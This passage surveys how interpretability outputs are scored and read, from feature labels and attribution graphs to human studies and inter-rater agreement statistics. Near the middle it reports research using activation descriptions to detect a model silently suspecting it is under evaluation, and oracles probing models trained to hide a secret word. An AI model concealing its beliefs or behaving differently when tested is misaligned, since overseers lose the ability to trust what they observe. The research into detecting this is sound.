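Predicting an activation for every token is also expensive. The research group EleutherAI estimated that it would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses a cheaper method from Paulo and colleagues, which replaces the predictions with simpler tests. In a detection test, a judge model reads the label and decides which of several passages activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, software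 marks some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

### What a detection score of 0.75 means

Suppose the judge reads the label "fluid in the body" and 100 passages, of which 50 activate feature 4,310. It picks out 45 of those 50 and wrongly picks 20 of the other 50. Its sensitivity is 45/50 and its specificity is 30/50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

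(0.90 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.75

Balanced accuracy is useful when there are more passages of one kind than the other, because guessing would still give 0.5. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), for example, the judge saw 10 passages that strongly activated a feature and 15 random ones. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right 60% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5.

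A score of 0.75 doesn't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. With the narrower label "fluid around the lungs", the judge might pick out only 30 of the activating passages and wrongly pick 5 of the others, which also gives 0.75.

The even split also makes a broad label look better than it would in ordinary text, where the feature might be active in one passage in 100. Out of 10,000 passages of ordinary text, the judge would correctly pick 90 and wrongly pick 3,960, so only about 2% of its picks would be right.

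A label's score depends heavily on which passages are chosen as ones that don't activate the feature, because random passages about football are easier to reject than passages about brake fluid. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a different test, in which a language model writes 40 texts that fit the label and 40 that are completely unrelated to it. This can reveal that a label is too broad, because some of the texts that fit it won't activate the unit. It is much less likely to reveal that a label is too narrow, because the unrelated texts won't include the cases the label leaves out.

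With 50 passages of each kind, the margin of error is about 0.08, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.83. An activation strength of 0.6 also counts the same as one of 8.2 in a detection test. The test can't show whether the feature affects what the chatbot writes, because the judge sees only text and a label.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

A feature's apparent meaning can depend on which collection the passages come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, searched four collections of sentences for those that most activated single neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what songs meant, those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a briefcase,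 pocket or coat. A researcher with only one of these three collections could have confidently written a label that the other two contradicted.

The researchers then read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Two people annotated each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, though there was no reason to think those directions stood for concepts. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

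Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be close together and to have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, so its top sentences come from a different part of the space. The annotators contributed too, because they recorded patterns at different rates. One recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns for 25.

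Some directions keep a stable meaning across collections of sentences, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find it. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four collections into five bands by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with about one in 60 expected by chance. The trend appeared in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, when chance would produce far fewer than one in a million.

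Ameisen and colleagues' feature pages partly solve this problem. They draw on several public collections, including conversations with chatbots, and show examples from the maximum activation down towards zero, so a reader can notice when a pattern holds only for the strongest activations or in one kind of text.

### Features from models that have learned nothing

Training selects the directions in a sparse autoencoder, which might make them safer than random ones. Heap and colleagues tested this with a version of the scrambling test for saliency maps. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then trained autoencoders on the original and randomised models, labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels, mainly with fuzzing.

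In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave a token new random numbers each time it appeared.

The control suggests why. Even in a random network, the word "fluid" produces similar activations wherever it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. The label "the word 'fluid'" would then be accurate and its high score justified, but the label wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned anything.

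To detect such simple features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one spreads its activation over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it tended to stay low. The measure therefore picked up a difference that the label scores had missed, though it is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, since the meaningless control had high entropy too.

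Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites their paper under an earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". Their current title moves the criticism from the autoencoders to the scores, which fits the evidence better.

Other results are more favourable to the scores. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that label scores clearly distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that random models scored lower at the smallest sizes they tested, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Another group found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that text already has the sparse structure an autoencoder looks for, because most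 words are rare, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. They recommend running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the model every time. If feature 4,310's neighbours averaged 0.75 and the randomised copy's features averaged 0.73, a reader could infer very little from the scores about what the chatbot's model had learned.

### Attribution graphs

A feature page covers a single feature, while an attribution graph is a diagram of how features combine to produce one output from one prompt. Šekrst and Geld describe the best-known example, in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin".

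Software computes the graph from a substitute for the model. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the output of the model's units using a small number of active features, then replace the units with these features. In tests on an 18-layer model, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original for only half the prompts.

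For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add a correction for everything that the features miss. They also hold the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, at the values it had in the original run. Because these steps force the substitute's output to match the original's exactly, the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer by the same steps.

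The strength of each link in the graph is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by a weight. A feature with an activation of 4, connected by a link with a weight of 0.5, adds 2 to the input of the next feature. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software prunes the graph to the parts that most influence the output. The table shows the effect of pruning on one graph, taken from a model completing an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that the remaining features account for.

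| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then label the remaining features by hand. They sometimes start from an automatic label, but have generally found human labels more reliable. They also group features by hand. When the model completed the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Without grouping, many graphs would be hard to follow, because features are often narrower than the concept a reader has in mind. For example, twelve prompts led Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "during", but no single feature was active on all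 twelve.

The researchers had a rare chance to check their own labels for arithmetic features, because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found numerous mistakes, including a feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" that actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They were experts on the method, and arithmetic has clear answers, so labels for features related to refusing a request or detecting a lie are probably less accurate. Nobody can list every case to check those labels.

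Researchers test a reading of the graph by changing features in the original model. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model uses the step through Texas, because its answer could have differed from what the graph predicted. The results were less consistent for the sum 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

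In the graphs, one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and got worse with each further layer.

Software can calculate the links and prune the graph automatically, but the researcher chooses the prompt, the output to explain and the pruning threshold, labels and groups the features, and decides which part of the graph to present. The interventions also involve judgement. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. A researcher who can choose the layers after seeing the effects is more likely to confirm an interpretation than one who has to fix them in advance.

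A reader also needs to know what the graph leaves out. When a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to tokens after "(B)". It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step happened in the attention, which the method holds fixed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws these graphs for several open models, so people outside the company can now encounter such problems too.

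### Descriptions in plain language

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into English and back again, do away with separate labels. Their training score is the share of variation that survives the round trip:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the describing and rebuilding models on summaries of text, which brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

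Šekrst and Geld argue that this score rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, which is different from explaining it. Similarly, a librarian can use a shelf mark to find a book without learning anything about its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar method by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the two halves of the system worked together, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

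Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also ran tests with known answers, such as whether a judge could work out a user's occupation from the descriptions. Results improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all of these tests.

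*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) had shown that this was a serious weakness in earlier methods. On six sets of factual questions, a version of Llama 3 trained to read activations averaged 64%, the same as an ordinary copy that saw only the text. When the describing model had learned facts that the model being described had not, it often included them in its descriptions. A factually correct description can therefore still be wrong about the model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses this by judging separately whether each claim is true and whether it has a basis in the activation.

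Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age group of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of people writing in English. For almost all of the 32 wordings of each question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. This is the best answer so far to Li and colleagues' objection, but it holds only for models of about that ability. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

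Another of their tests examined whether a description could show why a model made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If it answered the last question wrongly, the researchers removed the square and asked again to see whether the square had misled it. A judge then had to work this out from the description alone. The judge's accuracy rose early in training and then stopped improving, even when the researchers gave activations from more layers to the describing model. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

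Bazzani and Mossing also found direct support for Šekrst and Geld's argument. All of their test scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or the method Qwen had used on a mathematics problem. A developer who relied on the reconstruction score would have kept training and ended up with descriptions that were less useful for those purposes.

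Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training did not make false claims rarer either. Their practice of reading for recurring themes has some support, though, because claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a judge that rewarded true ones during a short final stage of training. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. In both studies, the researchers could check only claims about the text, and the accuracy of those claims may be a poor guide to the accuracy of claims about the model's intentions.

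Activation oracles, a related kind of model, answer specific questions about an activation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested them on models trained to keep a secret word, so that each question had a known right answer. The word was readable only in a run of neighbouring layers, such as layers 9 to 32 of Qwen3-8B. If an oracle finds nothing, the activation may therefore have come from the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rephrasing of the question moved their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

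The hardest claims to test are those about a model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. The descriptions indicated suspicion in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. For 10 of 16 evaluations, they indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. They object that it could be a response to artificial wording or benchmark format, either of which would have produced the same results as a belief that it was being tested.

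## Do trained readers interpret these outputs correctly?

A saliency map or a page of activating examples can reflect a model accurately and still mislead its reader. Researchers test how well people read such displays by asking them questions with known answers. They have tested online workers, data scientists, doctors and specialists in model internals, but have rarely given more than one of these groups the same task.

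### Predicting a unit's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test for units inside an image network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit of Inception-V1 and nine that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, activates it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

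The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time (±4 points) when the example images were feature visualisations and 92% of the time (±2 points) when they were ordinary photographs. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline. Photographs also made participants more confident and almost four seconds faster. Without any examples, participants did little better than chance.

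A second experiment, with 23 people, compared newcomers with people who knew image networks or feature visualisation. The researchers expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference. This is evidence against the view that these outputs need trained readers, but only for this task, which mostly requires noticing what nine pictures have in common. With so few people, the experiment could also have missed a modest advantage for the experts.

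The hospital would need a harder test for the caption "fluid in the lung", because two X-rays from opposite ends of unit 212's range probably differ in many ways besides fluid. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could identify which part of an image matters to a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activates the unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different area. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

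Online workers who saw feature visualisations chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those who saw other kinds of example, including ordinary photographs, and 60% for those who saw none. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that feature visualisations isolate the cause of a unit's response better than photographs do. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have been right 63% of the time by always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

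Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers. They had designed the task and knew the method well, so their scores are probably close to the best a person can do with these images. The workers agreed only moderately with one another (average kappa of no more than 0.40).

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the easier task again, with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 online workers. When the examples were photographs, workers were right about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't help, and workers did worse on some newer designs than on Inception-V1.

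The 80% accuracy depends on test photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers also used test photographs from slightly less extreme positions, beginning with the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were feature visualisations. How well people understood a unit in the easy version didn't reliably predict how well they understood it in the harder versions. People had evidently learned to recognise a unit's strongest responses without learning much about the rest of its behaviour. No experts took part, so the study doesn't show whether training would have reduced the drop in accuracy.

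### Data scientists and their own tools

Experts might have a bigger advantage with tools they use at work. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each had a short tutorial and one explanation tool. Five used SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each input, so a user can see every effect on a chart.

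The researchers built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 used to judge incomes today | 10 |
| Too few errors shown to suggest improvements | 8 |
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| The same information in two columns | 3 |
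| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

Most participants noticed two of the problems, both of which they could have recognised without studying a chart closely. The false ages produced a visible spike at 38, which seven of the 11 participants accepted. One wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

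Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately explain what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant, and more than half misunderstood it completely, often taking it for the prediction itself. The researchers showed some participants charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were about as willing to deploy it.

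People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Those with longer experience were also less willing to deploy the model. These analyses were exploratory, and the links with confidence were weak. The correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations was −0.17, so experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in ages, while another with four years' experience noticed nothing wrong with the rearranged charts.

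GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. A company could therefore reduce some mistakes by choosing a model with simpler explanations, without training anyone. Both tools displayed tables of data, though, and people may make different mistakes with images.

### A false cue that nobody mentioned

The spike at 38 was at least visible on the chart. The hospital's problem with the portable machine is worse, because a radiologist may have no reason to suspect that the program responds to the machine. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training models to rely on a false cue, such as a text tag added to every training image of one class.

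The researchers asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a program that identifies dog breeds. About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible false cues. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad saliency maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV, which scores how strongly a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, affects an output. The table gives the median ratings.

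| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. This slightly understates the effect of the maps and concept scores, which lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. These explanations made people hesitate, but a hospital that hesitated might still buy the program. The ratings are also rough, since people who had a warning but saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

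Some of the errors come from the maps rather than their readers. In a separate test on X-rays of hands, the researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Plain gradient maps scored 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it, however skilled the reader. All the map methods had trouble with a blurred background, which leaves no distinct object to highlight.

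*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal cues the user didn't know about, and proposes a way to score how well explanation methods do this. A good score would mean that the information is present, but a person would still have to notice it and recognise it as a fault. The ratings from the 200 participants suggest that many wouldn't.

### Doctors with AI advice

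Radiologists have knowledge of disease that most participants in these experiments lacked, so a map that highlights the wrong part of the chest should be a useful warning to them. In 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by asking 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI predictions, for example by the patient's age. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps that showed what the AI had relied on.

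Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from the normal AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The maps recovered 2.3 of the lost points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That range includes a useful benefit, no benefit and slight harm, but even its upper end is below the 11.3 points lost. The participants were not radiologists, who might have reacted differently to a highlight in an odd place.

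In a 2024 trial by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, *Care to Explain?*, 220 radiologists and doctors from emergency and internal medicine read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the relevant area marked on the image, while others saw a comparison with typical examples of the disease. When the advice was correct, doctors who saw marked areas were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw comparisons. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Marking the area made doctors more likely to accept good advice, but with either kind of explanation, most doctors were wrong when the advice was wrong. Both radiologists and other doctors also placed more trust in the marked areas, whether or not the advice was right.

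*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. On average, the prediction helped each surgeon read about 1.3 more scans correctly. Adding the map raised that by another 0.2, which was not a statistically significant gain. A hospital that only wants more accurate diagnoses may get nearly all of the benefit from a good prediction.

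Survey results look more favorable. In one survey covered by the review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps as trustworthy and easy to understand. Those ratings can't show whether the clinicians would have noticed a wrong map. The review judged only 15.7% of its studies to have a low risk of bias.

Showing readers deliberately false explanations would be a better test. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a study of AI advice on insulin doses that included such a test. The researchers shuffled the reasons given for each dose without telling the clinicians. If shuffled reasons reassure doctors as much as genuine ones, the reassurance comes from having an explanation at all. A radiology trial could do the same by pairing X-rays with other patients' heat maps.

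### Three experts and 16,384 features

Doctors who read a heat map are usually experts on the disease and not on the method. Kim and colleagues studied the opposite case with their DECODE software. Three researchers, each with one to three years' experience of studying model internals, examined features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Gemma-2-9b, an open language model from Google. Their task was to assign each of the 16,384 features to one of five categories:

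| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary |
| Well explained | The automatic labels fit the examples |
| Missed syntax | The labels overlook a shared form, such as a prefix |
| Missed context | The labels overlook a shared topic or tone |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern |

For each feature, the experts could see activating examples, labels from three language models and their scores. Each expert made 138 to 168 judgements by hand in about two hours. The software then learned from these judgements and sorted the remaining features.

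The researchers graded the results against reference answers for the 233 features that at least one expert had put into a final category by hand. One of the study's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 each labelled these features without seeing the experts' choices. The author then read the model's reasons and decided on the final answers.

The grade was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. F1 combines the share of a category's members that the labels found with the share of that category's labels that were correct. A perfect set of labels would score 1. The comparison used automatic label scores and other measurements, with fixed cut-offs and no human judgement.

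| Who or what assigned the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the software's extension | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, hand-made labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The software's extension only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

A single expert's complete labelling was barely better than the automatic scores. The experts' own judgements were much better, but the software extended them badly to other features. For example, one expert labelled three features by hand as missed syntax, which became 70 after the extension, while another labelled six, which became 1,187. The extension may be more accurate elsewhere, because the reference set includes many ambiguous features that the software was designed to send to the experts.

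Combining the experts' labels helped mainly because it replaced the software's guesses with hand-made labels. Every feature in the reference set had at least one hand-made label, so the three experts' combined labelling needed no guesses there. Across the three sessions, replacing guesses corrected a net 158 labels, while majority voting on features with several hand-made labels corrected only 9 more. This is why the experts' combined score of 0.62 is no higher than their individual scores for hand-made labels.

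Opposite mistakes also led to similar overall grades. The table shows the share of each category's features identified from the automatic scores and in the experts' complete labellings.

| Category | Automatic scores | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 77% | 23% to 44% |
| Well explained | 84% | 55% to 75% |
| Noisy activation | 10% | 67% to 87% |

The automatic scores classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained, so a safety researcher who relied on them would trust many features with no clear meaning. The experts caught most of these, which is the study's best evidence for trained reading. But the experts missed more than half of the split concepts, which the scores were much better at finding. The scores did well on the first two categories partly because they put most features into one of the two.

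The experts agreed moderately well with one another, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.66. These were calculated from no more than 33 features, because the experts mostly labelled different ones by hand. They disagreed mainly about how clear a pattern had to be for a feature to count as well explained rather than noisy.

The reference answers limit what can be concluded from the grades. They are one author's judgments, based on the same displays the experts used and on categories the research team had invented. Nobody knows what the features really represent. The two rarest categories also had only 16 and 11 members, so 12% of the features determined two fifths of the grade. These limits make the difference between 0.36 and 0.41 too small to mean much, but they are much less likely to explain the difference between 10% and at least 67% on noisy features.

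### Anchoring

One expert usually read the automatic labels before the examples. For feature 10,361, the labels agreed on "missing". The expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the labels as inadequate. The expert later looked again, noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words, and changed the verdict to "well explained". The same thing happened with two more features.

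Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to judge evidence by whatever suggestion came first. In this case, it made the expert reject correct labels, because the expert was looking for one word and missed the broader pattern. People usually worry about the opposite error, that a suggested label will make a reader accept something false. The other two experts formed their own idea from the examples first and did not reverse any verdicts in this way.

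Three reversals by one person are weak evidence. The same expert's hand-made labels had the highest grade of the three, 0.65, so the habit can't have done much overall harm by the author's standard. But Claude's reasons may have influenced that standard, because the author read them before settling on the final answers. If those reasons were persuasive but wrong, an expert who judged the feature correctly would have lost marks.

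### Habits that helped

Reading the examples before the label takes no extra work, and Kim and colleagues recommend that software enforce this order. At the hospital, radiologists could write down what unit 212's example X-rays have in common before they see the caption "fluid in the lung". If several of them independently wrote "fluid", that would be better evidence for the caption than if they had all agreed with it after reading it.

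Examples that don't activate a unit also help. When Borowski and colleagues showed people one photograph that strongly activates a unit, participants predicted its response correctly 73% of the time. With nine such photographs and nine that activate the unit least, accuracy rose to 91%. Accuracy with feature visualisations rose less, from 64% to 72%. Three participants said the least activating images were important to their decisions. The gain with photographs is much larger than any difference between experts and novices in the prediction experiments, so a hospital with a limited budget might do better to ask for more examples than to hire a specialist to look at a few.

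Comparing two features' examples also helped in the DECODE study. One expert found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both labels looked accurate.

A reader also needs to suspect a specific false cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise users who suspect one to choose images that contain it and ask for the explanation of the class associated with it. A radiologist who knows how the hospital takes its X-rays can suggest such a cue, while someone who knows only about neural networks might never think of the portable machine.

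Even then, fixed examples can't settle whether the suspicion is right. One of the DECODE experts asked for a box where they could type new text and see whether a feature responded. Radiologists could likewise ask the company for a way to test new images, then run X-rays of healthy lungs from the portable machine through the program.

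## What is done when experts disagree

Suppose three doctors grade one of the hospital chatbot's explanations, and two pass it while one fails it. The doctor who failed it may have noticed a dangerous error that the others missed, or may just be harder to please. The hospital can't tell which from the votes, and it should respond differently in each case.

### Why experts disagree

| Source of disagreement | Clue | Remedy |
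|---|---|---|
| Slips | Graders change their own answers on a second look | Grade again, or add graders and take a vote |
| Differing skill | Some graders do worse on items with known answers | Give skilled graders more weight, or refer disputes to them |
| Differing strictness | One grader passes fewer items of every kind | Practise on shared examples, and have the same people grade every model |
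| A vague question | Graders apply different rules or guess at missing facts | Rewrite the question or supply the facts |
| Several defensible answers | The split survives a discussion of the same facts | Record the split |

Even specialists are often inconsistent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), an analysis of how doctors grade AI answers, cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. On borderline cases known as atypia, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

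AI judges also make mistakes, and repeating their judgements helps a little. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three language models each check three times whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Taking the majority of each model's three verdicts raised its balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off the randomness in the models' output gave slightly lower accuracy than an average single run.

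### Krippendorff's alpha

Evaluators usually measure how much graders disagree before looking for the cause. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, is designed for two graders who rate the same items. Krippendorff's alpha covers less tidy cases:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the example of two people, Meg and Owen, who label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Their observed disagreement is 0.40. Their 20 labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two labels picked at random from these would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, so agreement on 60% of the items is barely better than chance here.

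Alpha is more useful than kappa when there are more than two graders, when some of them skip items, or when the categories have an order. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people sort 12 items into categories numbered 1 to 5 and leave seven of the 48 ratings blank. Alpha is 0.74 if every disagreement counts equally. If the categories are points on a scale, so that confusing 1 with 4 is worse than confusing 1 with 2, alpha rises to 0.85, because most conflicting ratings are only one step apart.

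The two statistics also treat strictness differently. Passonneau and Carpenter explain in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that kappa bases chance agreement on each grader's own mix of labels, while alpha bases it on everyone's labels pooled. Suppose one doctor passes 90 of 100 explanations and another passes 50, all of which the first doctor also passed. They agree on 60, which gives a kappa of 0.20 but an alpha of only 0.05, because alpha counts the difference in strictness fully as disagreement. Alpha is the better choice if the hospital wants its doctors to be interchangeable.

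Skewed ratings lower alpha just as they lower kappa. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who each use one label 95% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so if the raters agree on 90% of the items, their kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, recommends a statistic called AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when ratings are skewed. The same two raters have an AC1 of 0.89.

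If two raters each fail 5 of 100 answers and disagree on 10, they never failed the same answer. AC1 is high because they agree on 90 passes, and kappa is low because they have no agreement about failures. The high AC1 therefore doesn't show that the raters are good or that kappa is faulty. A hospital looking for rare, dangerous explanations should care more about the failures.

The choice of statistic can also change which automated judge looks best. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan et al., 2025) compared language models with human raters on a legal search task. GPT-4o's raw agreement with the humans was 56%, but it scored 0.35 by kappa, 0.70 by alpha and 0.78 by one version of AC2, which extends AC1 to ordered scales. The open model Prometheus had a higher alpha than Llama 2 (0.43 compared with 0.32), but Llama 2's ranking of documents was closer to the humans' ranking. The paper advises against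 relying on alpha alone when ratings are skewed.

### Votes, senior adjudicators and discussion

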